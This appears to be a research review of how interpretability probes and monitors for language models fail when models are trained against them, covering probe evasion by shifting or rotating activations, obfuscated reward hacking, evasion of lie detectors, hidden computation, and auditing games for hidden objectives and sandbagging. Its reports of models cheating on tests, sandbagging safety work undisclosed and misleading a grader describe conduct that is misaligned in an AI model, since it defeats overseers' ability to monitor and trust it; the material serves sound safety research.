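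Direct testing works without an attribution method. To learn whether a model responds to a feature, one can change the feature and run the model again. Suppose the output changes by at most L per unit of input, and the tester wants to detect an effect of size ε within a distance δ. Bilodeau and colleagues show that n random tests never raise a false alarm and detect the effect with probability at least

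1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

With L = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, five tests give a 92% detection rate. But the number of tests needed grows exponentially with the number of features that vary together. For ten features, such as the pixels of a watermark, detecting over 90% of effects takes roughly 20,000 tests. Running that many is practical, but testing every combination of pixels in a photograph is not.

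### Recent tests of the defences

Some saliency maps can now be certified as robust to changes in the image. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025), in *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, add random noise to an image many times and check whether each pixel stays among the highest-scoring ones. If a pixel does so often enough, a theorem guarantees that it will keep its place in the smoothed map under any change to the image up to a set size. In the main tests, that size was a total length of 0.10 across about 150,000 colour values, so the guarantee covers only very small changes.

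The plain gradient and integrated gradients had almost no pixels certified as stable when the researchers applied them to the input. RISE, which hides random parts of the image and records the effect on the output, had the most. But stable maps were not necessarily meaningful, since the gradient's maps at the network's last layer had high certification rates yet located the right object no better than chance.

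Changing how a network trains looks more promising than smoothing it afterwards. Mehrpanah and colleagues report that a larger learning rate cut the sensitivity of ResNet50's gradient explanations from 0.61 to 0.10, on a scale that runs to about 2, and raised accuracy to 83%. Penalizing the gradient directly did about as well, but training took around four times as long. These gains often did not carry over to explanations based on a transformer's attention weights, which limits their relevance to language models.

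Adversarial training, which trains a network on deliberately disturbed inputs, has mixed effects on attribution maps. According to Bordt and colleagues, it brings gradients closer to the directions in which the data vary. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) found that it made maps more stable overall when inputs changed, but could make them less stable when the prediction stayed the same. Adding a smoothing step inside the network helped. Some of the instability in such tests may come from the model itself. Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Robustness*, criticise existing measures for largely ignoring differences in the model's outputs, a problem that also affects tests of SAE features.

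None of these input defences protects an auditor from a dishonest developer. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026) describes a score that ranked the correct explanation first in every case of deception the paper replicated. But *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) notes that detection cannot eliminate such deception in general.

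An auditor who sees only a sample of decisions and explanations is in an especially weak position. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, proved that the number of examples needed for an audit is roughly inversely proportional to the share of the data that each explanation covers. In one of their cases, any reasonably accurate linear explanation covers at most 3^(1−d) of the data, where d is the number of input dimensions. With 20 dimensions, that is less than one data point in a billion. They conclude that auditors need access to the model itself.

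### From inputs to activations

Free directions also exist for tools that read activations. The theorem by Anders and colleagues holds for any smooth function on any smooth surface, so x can be an activation and f the layers after it. It is unclear how much freedom those layers have, but the projection tests on GPT-2 suggest that later layers use some directions in which activations barely vary.

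In the thermometer example, attribution patching from (0, 0) to (1, 1) gives an estimated effect of (1 − c) + c = 1, whatever c is. The data therefore determine the total effect but not how it divides between the two coordinates, which depends on c. Researchers want that division when they score individual neurons or SAE entries. Exact ablation has a similar limitation. Resetting only x₁ to 0 changes the output by 1 − c, which accurately describes the model, but at a point that never occurs in the data.

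In the demonstrations of harmless-looking explanations, a developer deliberately altered the model to mislead someone else. With interpretability tools, by contrast, the developer usually wants an accurate reading, and ordinary training does not reward any particular value of c. Training that penalised the tool's report would reward some values over others. Since changing c does not reduce accuracy on the data, a model could satisfy the penalty without changing its behaviour there.

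Honest developers already apply this kind of pressure when they penalise a model's attribution to a feature it should ignore. *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* (2025) measured how sensitive models remained to such features. With a standard penalty on the gradient, sensitivity fell from 497 to about 4 on the DecoyMNIST dataset but only from 6,742 to 5,763 on DecoyDERM, and it rose from 4,011 to 4,520 on a set of plant images. One possible reason is that a small gradient at the training examples does not prevent the output from changing a short distance away.

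A penalty designed to hold throughout a neighbourhood reduced the measure to 1.3 on DecoyDERM and 89 on the plant images. But on the plant images, sensitivity to the relevant features fell almost as steeply, from 4,411 to 98, so the model may have become less responsive to everything. The researchers could make this comparison because they knew which feature the model should ignore and could change it directly. A developer who penalises a model when a tool reports deception may have no equivalent feature to change.

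## What happens when models are trained against probes

Training a model against a probe is the most direct test of premise 4, that some pressure pushes dangerous computation into the part a tool omits. Researchers penalise the model when the probe fires, then measure the probe's score and the model's behaviour separately. If the score falls but the behaviour continues, training has moved the computation to where the probe does not detect it.

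### How little a frozen probe constrains

A frozen probe stays the same while the model trains. A linear probe reads only one direction out of thousands in the model's activations, so a penalty on its score doesn't constrain activations along the others. The model can satisfy the penalty in at least two ways without changing its behaviour.

A model trained against a probe can evade it by shifting every activation by the same amount. Suppose harmful responses score 2, harmless ones score −2, and the penalty disappears once every score is −1 or lower. If training adds a constant vector that lowers all scores by 3, the harmful responses score −1 and the harmless ones −5. The penalty is now zero and a threshold at 0 flags no responses, but the gap between the two groups is still 4. Later layers can compensate for the constant, and a new threshold at −3 would separate the groups as well as before.

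The other way a model can evade the probe is to move the concept to a different direction. If training rotates the difference between harmful and harmless activations until it is perpendicular to the probe's direction w, both groups get the same score. The frozen probe then does no better than chance, although a new probe fitted to the changed model would work perfectly.

A model may have many directions that a probe could use, even before it is trained against one. Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, fitted ten toxicity probes to different samples of 500 responses and found an average cosine similarity of only 0.25 between the probes' directions. At that similarity, deleting one direction from the activations would leave about 97% of the length of another (√(1 − 0.25²) ≈ 0.97). Some of this variety is probably noise from the small samples.

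Refitting a probe on the changed model can correct for both a shift and a rotation. Developers can refit it throughout training, so that the penalty follows the concept, or fit a fresh probe afterwards to see what the model still represents.

### Two routes for the gradient

A penalty can change the text a model writes or the activations that go with a given text. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, separate the two effects. Let π(y) be the probability of a response y and p(y) the probe's score when the model processes it. In simplified form, the gradient of the average score is

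∇E[p(y)] = E[p(y) ∇log π(y)] + E[∇p(y)]

The log π term changes how often the model gives each response, while the ∇p term changes the score of a response without changing its text. Training with gradients through the probe can use both terms, but the ∇p term disappears if the score is used only as a reward.

Suppose a model can answer a question with a lie that the probe scores 0.9 or a truthful answer that it scores 0.2. If the score is used only as a reward, the update makes the truthful answer more likely, but nothing in the update directly lowers the lie's score. If gradients flow through the probe, the update can instead change the model's weights so that the same lie scores 0.2.

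Using the probe's score as a reward can still fail, because it favours any lies that score low from the start, as Byrnes pointed out. The weights that determine the text also produce the activations, so learning to write differently can change the activations as a side effect. Developers can keep this from affecting the score by running the probe on a frozen copy of the original model, because the score then depends only on the text. But the probe then no longer reads what the trained model computes.

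### Probes that fail with no penalty applied

A probe can stop working after training even if the training didn't penalise its score. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) fitted linear probes for four safety-related properties to Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, then updated the models in ordinary ways. After fine-tuning with small add-on weight matrices, a common method, the frozen probes' AUROC fell by at least 0.05 in about 43% of cases and ended below 0.70 in about 14%. Quantisation, which stores the weights at lower precision, caused a fall of at least 0.05 in only about 2% of cases.

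The information had mostly survived. In the 42 cases where Duan fitted fresh probes, they recovered a median of 98% of the lost performance. Duan also used unlabelled prompts to fit a map from the new activations back to the old ones. With this map, the original probe recovered at least half of the lost performance in all 111 cases that needed repair.

Other studies found the same kind of drift. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) reports that probes on Qwen2.5-3B lost about 8–10 AUROC points after refusal fine-tuning. Dingeto found that probes fell to near chance within 1,500 steps of continued training, and that a similar map restored them in all nine cases tested. A rotation alone recovered only about half the loss, so the representation had also stretched or sheared.

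AUROC can miss a shift like the one in the example, because it depends only on the order of the scores. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, set thresholds to flag 1% of harmless prompts and kept them fixed while the model changed. In the worst of 18 comparisons, the probe then flagged 15% of harmless prompts, although AUROC changed by less than 0.006 in every comparison. In one case, the rate of false alarms at least halved, so the probe was more permissive than its owner intended. Resetting the threshold on stored harmless prompts restored the intended rate without new labels in the nine cases where they tested it.

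A probe's failure is weak evidence that a penalty taught the model to evade the probe. Researchers need to compare the result with that of similar training without the penalty.

### Gradients through the probe

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) provides the clearest comparison of frozen and refitted probes. For the harmfulness experiments, researchers at ETH Zurich and in Tübingen used Mistral 7B, which has no moderation mechanism, and a version of Llama 3 8B from which they had removed the tendency to refuse. At each of 50 training steps, the model answered a batch of harmful and harmless prompts. The researchers then sent gradients through the probe to push the model's activations towards the probe's harmless side. A KL penalty, which measures how far the model's output probabilities have moved from the original model's, limited changes on ordinary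 prompts.

With frozen probes, the penalty fell to zero, but the models still complied with harmful requests. Their harmful compliance scores stayed above 0.40 for every model and probe type. Much as in the shift example, the activations for harmful and harmless responses remained separable, but both had moved to the harmless side of the fixed boundary.

The researchers also refitted the probes after every model update, using the same labelled responses each time. Harmful compliance then fell substantially, while scores on general tests stayed close to the original model's. By the end of training, the refitted linear probe's direction had turned by up to about 90° from where it began.

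The method also worked for honesty in Qwen3-14B. On 100 prompts that pressured the model to contradict its own beliefs, its honesty score rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with one continuously refitted linear probe per layer, and to 0.75 with several.

Part of the fall in harmfulness came from odd or broken answers. The selected models explicitly refused at most 1% of harmful requests. They often reinterpreted the request, for example by giving a harmless recipe when asked how to make a bomb, and many answers were garbled, especially Mistral's. The probe penalises harmful activations but does not specify what a good answer looks like. The honesty results are more convincing on this point because the answers remained coherent and relevant.

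Fel and colleagues at Goodfire studied an image classifier trained to tell land birds from water birds. In the training images, every land bird appeared on land and every water bird on water. The researchers penalised the classifier's reliance on the background along one direction in its activations. When they kept that direction fixed, the classifier improved on birds with the wrong background, but it also began to represent the background along another direction. When they recomputed the direction every 50 steps, accuracy on the worst group of images rose from about 85% to 95%.

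Their analysis of a linear model suggests why this happens. The new representation grows at a rate proportional to the correlation between the concept and the remaining error on the task. Training therefore rebuilds a concept fastest when the concept would help most with the task. If this carries over to language models, deception that earns a high reward would be more likely to return along a new direction than deception that earns none.

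A probe can also fail when training changes the behaviour as intended. In another experiment by Fel and colleagues, a probe penalty suppressed reward hacking, or earning a high reward without doing the task as intended. Letting gradients flow through the probe made the original probe much worse at detecting reward hacking, but a refitted linear probe could detect it again.

### The probe's score as a reward

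*The Obfuscation Atlas* (Taufeeque, Heimersheim and colleagues, 2026) studies models trained with a deception probe's score as part of the reward. The models trained on coding tasks where they could also earn reward by cheating on the tests. The study distinguishes four outcomes. A model may become honest, or it may deceive openly despite the penalty. It may also keep deceiving while its activations change so that the probe no longer detects it, or change its policy so that it deceives in ways the probe scores as honest.

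A strong enough KL penalty and a large enough weight on the probe's score could produce honest models. Activations drifted away from the probe even in runs with no probe penalty. According to the study's theory of policy gradients, the probe penalty rewards only changes in the text, not changes in the activations for a fixed text, because no gradient passes through the probe.

Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, reached a different conclusion about the activations. They trained Qwen3-4B on programming problems with a loophole that let the model replace the tests, and repeated each experiment with ten random seeds. They penalised some runs using a probe fitted to data from other tasks, but most of those runs still learned to cheat.

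The researchers ran the same responses through the original and trained models and compared the probe's scores. At first, the trained model cheated in ways that the probe also missed when applied to the original model. After cheating had become common, the trained model's activations also began to score lower than the original's on the same text. By the end, this drift averaged −0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1, even though no gradient had passed through the probe.

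Ordinary drift does not fully explain this result. When Wong and colleagues dropped flagged responses from training instead of penalising them, they found no drift, although the models could still cheat in ways the probe missed. Drift also tended to increase with stronger penalties, but the correlation was weak (r = −0.24, or about 6% of the variation). The policy-gradient argument allows for drift as a side effect of learning to produce different text, so the theory and this measurement may both be right. The result comes from one model with 4 billion parameters, and the disagreement remains unresolved.

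Models cheated less often in runs where the monitor supplied more of the reward signal (r = −0.65). But when a graded penalty had twice the weight of the reward for correct code, 40% of runs ended with the model giving only wrong answers.

The predictability of the monitor's errors mattered more than its initial accuracy. Wong and colleagues simulated a monitor that was right 90% of the time and made its mistakes at random. Cheating earned 3.5 points but drew a 3-point penalty 90% of the time, for an average of 0.8. Trying to solve the problem honestly averaged more, about 1.25 points after penalties for false alarms. This monitor suppressed cheating at least as well as real monitors whose accuracy before training was similar or higher. A real monitor makes systematic mistakes, and the model can learn to produce more of the responses that the monitor misjudges.

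The experiments also tested Nanda's argument that training favours whichever strategy is easiest. All unmonitored runs learned to cheat on a set of hard programming problems, but only 60% did when the researchers replaced some of those problems with easier ones. Making honest solutions easier to find therefore reduced cheating even without a monitor.

Gupta and Jenner (2025) found in *RL-Obfuscation* that models trained to evade fixed activation monitors can evade some of them but not others.

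### Lie detectors in preference training

In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) trained a new version of Llama-3.1-8B using labels influenced by a lie detector. The detector was a linear probe that read only the original model's activations, so the new version could evade it only by changing what it wrote, not by changing its activations.

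The experiment used about 65,000 examples, each with a truthful answer and one that contradicted information in the prompt. A truthful answer was worth 1 point, an undetected lie 2 and a detected lie −1. If the detector catches a share t of lies, an average lie is worth

2(1 − t) − t = 2 − 3t

This is more than 1 only if t is below one third. So a model that could not tell which lies the detector would miss should become honest once the detector catches more than a third of its lies.

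Models trained with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that samples several answers and reinforces the better ones, became overwhelmingly deceptive when a lie detector caught fewer than about 70% of lies. They had learned which kinds of lies went undetected. When the detector caught 95% of lies, only 8% of the sampled answers were lies.

A stronger KL penalty also helped. With a detector that caught about 70% of lies, a weak penalty led to undetected lies in around 90% of answers, and the rate of deception approached zero as the penalty grew. The original model was already fairly honest, so the penalty worked partly by keeping the trained model close to an honest starting point. It would offer less protection if the original model were deceptive.

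DPO, which learns from fixed pairs of better and worse answers, gave deception rates below 25% for realistic detectors. The model does not generate its own answers during this training, so it has fewer chances to learn what the detector misses. Cundy and Gleave caution that larger models may need fewer examples to learn this.

The detector sometimes still gave useful information about models that had learned to get past it. In one test, 93% of a model's answers were lies, and nearly all scored below the threshold used in training. Many still scored much higher than honest answers, so a lower threshold would have caught them but also caused more false alarms. A model that has learned to stay below one threshold may therefore be easy to find with a different one.

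### Rewards from a frozen copy

Goodfire's *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) trained Gemma-3-12B to retract or correct false claims, using rewards from probes on a frozen copy of the original model. The complete system, which also used probes to find suspicious claims and chose the best of 32 proposed corrections, reduced hallucinations by 58%. Only 10 percentage points of that came from the trained model initially making fewer false claims. The rest came from the corrections and their effect on later text, so the 58% figure is fairly weak evidence of how training against the probe changed the model.

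Fel and colleagues tested a frozen copy more directly, returning to the harmfulness experiment from ETH Zurich. They used a fixed direction in the copy as the reward for reinforcement learning. At the same level of general performance, the resulting models were less harmful than those trained against continuously refitted probes, and they remained easier to monitor.

The earlier failure of frozen probes therefore depends on how the model is trained against them. When gradients pass through a frozen probe, the model can lower its score by shifting its activations. This does not work if the score comes from a frozen copy of the model, because the same text always gets the same score. However, a frozen copy does not help with deception that leaves no trace in the text, which is where reading the trained model's own activations would be most valuable.

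### Both routes on toxicity

Wehner and Fritz tried both routes on the small model Gemma-3-1B, using toxic online comments as prompts. In one experiment, a probe chose the better and worse responses for DPO, so its score affected only the model's preferences between outputs. In another, they fine-tuned the model on the toxic comments and sent gradients through a frozen probe to limit how toxic the model became. Before either experiment, the model gave toxic responses about 22–23% of the time.

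The table compares these models with versions trained without probes. The last three columns show the AUROC of the original probe, of probes not used in training, and of new probes fitted after training.

| Training | Toxic responses | Original probe | Held-out probes | Fresh probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, text classifier chooses | 11% | – | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| DPO, one probe chooses | 14% | 0.977 | 0.938 | 0.926 |
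| Fine-tuning, no penalty | 38% | 0.974 | 0.957 | 0.958 |
| Fine-tuning, gradients through one probe | 35% | 0.942 | 0.947 | 0.973 |

Surprisingly, using a text classifier instead of a probe in DPO made toxicity harder for probes to detect. Wehner and Fritz suggest that training on a probe's choices favors keeping the features that the probe reads. In the fine-tuning experiment, the gradient penalty slightly weakened the original probe, but newly trained probes worked about as well as before.

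These differences are too uncertain to show which route is safer. The researchers ran each experiment once and measured toxicity on 100 prompts, so the gap between 38% and 35% is three responses. Toxicity is also easy to detect in text, which makes it a poor substitute for the hidden behaviour that would justify using a probe.

Held-out monitors matter to the dispute over training on interpretability signals, because keeping some in reserve helps a developer only if they do not all fail together. Held-out toxicity probes mostly kept working here. Wong and colleagues got less encouraging results when they used language models to judge the text. Training against one judge lowered its accuracy by 43% and that of three held-out judges by 30–34%. The judges shared enough weaknesses that keeping three in reserve gave little protection.

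### What fresh probes can still read

Across most of these experiments, training moved information away from the monitored direction but left it linearly readable. In the selected models from the ETH Zurich study, fresh linear probes detected harmfulness with an AUROC of 0.85–0.90 after training and 0.88–0.89 before. For dishonesty, they scored 0.98–0.99 after training and 0.99 before. Fresh probes also worked on the models trained against frozen probes, including those that still complied with harmful requests.

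This supports a limited version of premise 4. Pressure from a probe can move information into the part that probe omits within 50 training steps. The results do not show that this pressure usually hides the information from every linear probe. Nanda's concern that repeated refitting would push a concept beyond the reach of any probe did not come true in the ETH Zurich runs. But those runs were short, and fresh probes became less accurate in some later layers when the researchers refitted the training probe from scratch after each update.

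The test with fresh probes is also limited because its labelled responses came from existing datasets, not from the trained models. It shows only that a trained model still represents harmfulness or dishonesty when it processes someone else's text. A model could in principle recognise another speaker's lie in the usual way while representing its own lies differently. Fitting probes to the trained model's own responses would better test whether developers can monitor it.

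A fresh linear probe can fail, for example, when a concept is stored in the product of two coordinates. Suppose the activation is equally likely to be (1, 1) or (−1, −1) when the concept is present, and equally likely to be (1, −1) or (−1, 1) when it is absent. Both groups average zero, and every linear probe has an AUROC of 0.5. But the product is 1 when the concept is present and −1 when it is absent, so a nonlinear probe can identify the concept perfectly.

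Fel and colleagues found this kind of encoding in their bird classifier. They trained the network while keeping the average activations for land and water backgrounds equal at one layer. At that layer, the original probe's AUROC was 0.44 and a refitted linear probe reached only 0.59, but a nonlinear probe scored above 0.98. Two layers later, linear probes worked again, because the network had converted the information back into a form they could read.

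Training sometimes removes the information a probe looks for. Some penalties at the classifier's last layer merged the representations of the two backgrounds, and even a refitted nonlinear probe failed there. Similarly, after Dingeto trained a model to make its activations match their own reconstructions, fresh linear probes could no longer recover previously readable facts, although the model predicted text as well as before. This loss may not be evasion, because a model cannot use a concept that is no longer available anywhere inside it. However, a test at one layer cannot establish that the concept is gone from the whole model.

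Fel and colleagues therefore propose testing monitors in stages. The developer first reuses the original probe, then fits a new linear probe and then a nonlinear one at the same layer. If all three fail, the developer tries another layer and finally a separate model that reads the input or output. If any of the first four stages recovers the concept, the information is still in the model, and the first stage to recover it shows what the original probe was missing.

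Training a new probe requires labelled examples, which may be scarce for the behaviour that matters most. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, tested probes trained on one to ten positive examples, for spam in Gemma-2-9B and dishonesty in Llama-3.3-70B. Adding hundreds or thousands of negative examples, instead of keeping the two classes equal, raised the average AUROC of the best probes by about 0.05 on both tasks. On the spam task, adding a few positive examples written by a language model helped about as much as doubling the number of real ones, but adding too many made the probes worse.

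After training a model against a probe, developers may struggle to find even a few examples of deception for training a new one. If the training worked, the model will rarely deceive. If it taught the model to deceive undetected, the model may deceive often but be caught rarely. Any examples developers do find will have been caught by some other check, so the new probe may learn to detect only the kind of deception that check catches.

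## Whether a model could conceal computation deliberately

In the probe experiments, training moved information away from the monitored direction without the model planning it. To conceal computation deliberately, a model would need a reason to do so and the ability to steer its activations into the part of the network that the tool omits. That part must also have room for useful computation, as premise 3 supposes. The concealment would succeed only if the developer's other checks also missed it, which is premise 5.

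### Room for a hidden signal

A hidden signal is useful only if later layers can read it. Suppose a model writes a signal of strength s along one direction, and a later layer reads the activation's component along that direction. In the earlier example, with 4,096 dimensions and 100 other active features of strength 1, random interference had a standard deviation σ of about 0.16. If the later layer treats any reading above s/2 as a yes, and the interference is roughly normal, its error rate is

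Q(s / 2σ)

where Q(x) is the chance that a standard normal variable exceeds x. A signal of strength 1 gives an error rate of about 0.07%, while strengths of 0.5 and 0.2 give about 5% and 26%. Errors also accumulate. A hidden chain of ten such steps would go right about 99% of the time at strength 1, but only about 57% of the time at strength 0.5.

Hidden signals also interfere with ordinary ones. One extra signal has almost no effect, but 100 active at once would raise σ to about 0.22. A later layer that detects an ordinary feature with a threshold of 0.5 would then be wrong about 1.2% of the time instead of 0.07%, so hiding a lot of computation would probably make the model less capable.

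Another obstacle for weak signals is that networks in superposition can learn negative biases that suppress interference, as Gorton and Lewis described. For example, a neuron that computes ReLU(x − 0.5) outputs zero when x is 0.2, so the signal is lost. The error term might then consist largely of small leftovers that the rest of the network filters out, and a computation confined to it would have no signal to use.

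But measured error terms do affect outputs, as the experiments on verb agreement showed, and thresholds do not rule this out. If a visible feature already brings the neuron's input to 0.45, a hidden signal of 0.2 raises its output from 0 to 0.15. Attention has no hard threshold, so adding 0.2 to a token's attention score multiplies its weight relative to other tokens by e^0.2, or about 1.22. An attention head can also average a weak signal over many tokens. If the interference on each token is independent, averaging over 25 tokens makes a signal of strength 0.2 as readable as one of strength 1 on a single token. The real gain would be smaller because neighbouring tokens share a topic.

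The objection also does not apply to signals that are strong but rare. An SAE tends to drop these because representing them barely reduces its training loss, yet they can exceed every threshold in the network. Rare signals are therefore a more serious gap for a defender than weak ones, and the natural remedy is to train the SAE on text in which the worrying behaviour would occur.

Theoretical work on computation in superposition gives some idea of how much hidden computation would fit. Adler and Shavit (2024) proved in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* that for a broad class of tasks, including logical operations on pairs of features, n neurons can compute at most on the order of n²/log n output features. Ignoring the constant, that limits 500 neurons, a few per cent of a typical MLP layer, to about 40,000 output features. Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) constructed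 deep networks of width d in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* that emulate sparse logical circuits of width roughly d^1.5. For d = 4,096, the circuit width is about 262,000, ignoring constants and logarithms. Their construction needs extra layers to remove accumulated interference, and a long hidden computation would presumably need something similar.

Width alone is unlikely to prevent a model from hiding a simple condition, such as whether it is being tested. Planning is harder to hide, because it takes many steps and each needs a signal well above the noise. Adler and Shavit's limit holds for any weights, but it is only an upper bound. Hänni and colleagues designed their networks' weights by hand, so it remains open whether training would find such a solution in a language model that must also perform other tasks.

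### Sensing and shifting activations

In neurofeedback, people learn to change a brain signal by watching a display of it. Ji-An, Xiong and colleagues (2025) adapted the method to Llama and Qwen models in *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control*. They averaged a model's activations over each sentence in a set about moral and immoral acts, then measured the average's component along a chosen direction. They labelled sentences above the median 1 and the others 0. The model then saw up to 256 labelled sentences in a prompt that described the labels as scores of its own activation but did not reveal the direction.

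In one test, the model had to write a new sentence that would earn a given label. This is an easy way to change activations, since a sentence about kindness produces different activations from one about theft. A stricter test fixed the sentence in advance, so the model could only shift its activations while processing it. Ji-An and colleagues measured control with Cohen's d,

d = (ā₁ − ā₀) / s

where ā₁ and ā₀ are the average readings when the model aims for each label, and s is their pooled standard deviation.

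Control was strongest along the direction a linear probe had found for morality. It was weaker along principal components, especially those with little variance. When the sentences were fixed, the effects followed a similar pattern but were much smaller, and close to zero in early layers. Control generally grew with depth and model size. The 70-billion-parameter Llama sometimes pushed the morality reading beyond its normal range when it could write its own sentences.

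The models also had trouble shifting their activations along one direction without also shifting them along others. Ji-An and colleagues divided the effect on the target component by the average effect across components. The ratio was above 1 on average for components 1 to 32 and below 1 for components 128 to 512. They infer that a model can control a space of between 32 and 128 dimensions, at most about 3% of the 4,096 dimensions of the smaller Llama's activations.

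This is a bigger problem for probes than for tools that discard low-variance directions, because the direction the models controlled best was the kind that a probe reads. To hide computation from a low-rank projection, a model would have to use the directions these models controlled least. The experiment also gave the models hundreds of readings from the monitor, which a deployed model would not normally see. However, the models were small by current standards, and control increased with size.

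A model might also predict the labels by judging the sentences, without sensing its activations. *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a way to distinguish sensing from judging by changing a model's internal state while keeping the text constant. In that experiment, the model's reports about its own beliefs changed accordingly.

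In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic added the vector for a concept to a model's activations and asked whether the model noticed an injected thought. Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept in about 20% of trials at the best layer and injection strength. Lindsey also had models write out a given sentence while thinking about an unrelated word. The word's representation was stronger when models were told to think about the word than when they were told not to. The models were thus representing something in their activations that did not appear in their text, but Lindsey's tool could still detect it along the word's usual direction.

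Models have patchy knowledge of their own workings. The survey *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026) reports that models can identify injected concepts only in certain scenarios, and that the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 could not tell how long its own reasoning was. Ji-An and colleagues cite a case in which Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 correctly, then described steps it had not used. A model that wrongly describes how it adds may also struggle to choose which computations to hide.

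### Reported motives

In October 2026, the safety organisation Apollo Research reported that the model GLM-5.3 occasionally considers, without prompting, how its actions in training will affect future models (*GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*). The model seemed to be protecting goals it thought its developers wanted, but Apollo warns that a model could protect bad goals by the same reasoning.

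OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra completed about 16% of the graded items on coding tasks presented as capabilities research, but only about 10% on matched tasks presented as safety research. The model did not disclose the underperformance, and OpenAI's monitors mostly missed it. The gap grew during reinforcement learning and was associated with the model's ethical doubts about the tasks, though OpenAI did not find the exact cause.

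Neither report shows that a model moved computation out of a tool's view. Apollo's evidence was reasoning that people could read. OpenAI's monitors did not recognise the behaviour, but deliberately poor work can look like an honest failure even if nothing about the model's activations is unusual.

In one case, a tool seems to have exposed a motive that the model left out of its text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe a training task in which Claude Mythos Preview was told not to use macros. It used one anyway and added a variable to its script stating that it had not. Natural language autoencoders suggested that the model was thinking about how to mislead a grader. If that reading is right, the motive was still present in the activations that the tool covers.

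### Audits for a hidden objective

In a red-team audit, one team plants a secret in a model and another tries to find it. The audits below test premise 5, but only under fairly mild conditions. Some of the models were trained to keep their secrets out of their answers, but none were trained against the tools that read their activations.

Current methods can work well when a model doesn't hide what it is doing. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) studied models trained to sabotage Anthropic but not to hide it. A person working with an automated auditing agent identified all three saboteurs and flagged neither of the two harmless models.

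For *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) first trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku on invented documents about 52 biases of reward models, which score answers during training. One supposed bias was a preference for recipes with chocolate. The researchers then trained the model to exploit most of these biases while concealing that it was doing so. Three of the four human teams that audited the model discovered this objective. The fourth team could query the model but had no access to its weights or training data.

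AI agents later repeated the audit. In Anthropic's *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents*, a single agent succeeded 13% of the time, and pooling many agents' findings raised this to 42%. Interpretability tools and a search through the training data were key. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that those agents could succeed with an SAE trained on the same data as the target model and failed with one whose training data lacked the invented documents. The SAE may have helped mainly by leading the agents to incriminating text, which might not exist for an objective that nobody planted.

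In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (2025), Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues rebuilt the model from Llama 3.3 70B and trained it to resist interrogation, which reduced its confession rate to nearly zero. Two sampling tricks that had sometimes exposed the original model also failed, including having it write the user's side of the conversation.

A standard SAE did better, even though it had not been trained on the invented documents. One of its 20 most active features fired where the model exploited its biases, for instance when it inserted a country's population in parentheses. But in the original Llama, the same feature fired mainly on chemistry and other technical text, and the researchers already knew the secret, so it isn't clear that an auditor would have recognised what the feature meant.

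Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then gave an agent natural language autoencoders trained only on generic text. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the agent found the hidden motivation in 12–15% of attempts without access to the training data. Agents without these autoencoders succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. SAEs revealed individual biases, such as the one for chocolate, but not the idea that connected them.

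The results also depended on which layer the autoencoder read. Output from an autoencoder just before the model's midpoint mentioned reward-model biases and sometimes named the fictional study behind them. Output from autoencoders two-thirds of the way through mentioned particular biases but not their common cause. A developer who read only the later layer would therefore have missed the objective.

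If a method detects such an objective 15% of the time when one exists, a single search that finds nothing would lower the estimated chance of one from 10% to only about 8.6%, even if the method never raised false alarms.

### The sandbagging game

Sandbagging means deliberately performing below one's ability on a test. The UK government's AI Security Institute ran a game to see whether auditors could detect it. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) describes five models, two of which underperformed unless the prompt contained a hidden password. One, Cedar, imitated a much weaker model on many tasks. The other, Oak, underperformed only on hacking exercises, and its password was a change in the indentation of the tool descriptions.

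The auditors classified only one of the five models correctly in the first phase. They concluded that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar". Their deception probes had given Cedar clearly raised scores across many tasks, but the auditors did not trust the probes enough to rely on them.

The auditors had some reason for doubt, because the rules allowed the red team to add behaviour that it expected to confuse activation-based detectors, though not to train models against them. Two models overused double negatives, which set off the probes even though one of the models was harmless.

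The probes failed on Oak, and later analysis found that their scores were no higher when Oak was sandbagging than when it had the password. Taylor and colleagues caution that both models may have learned a reflex, with no clear representation of themselves as underperforming for a deception probe to detect. The failure therefore does not necessarily mean that Oak was hiding deceptive computation somewhere else.

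The researchers used SAEs only after they knew which models were sandbagging. Features related to hedging, refusal and programming errors were active in both sandbagging models. But the most active feature in the original Llama on the same tests was also related to refusal, so auditors could have mistaken an honest model for a sandbagger.

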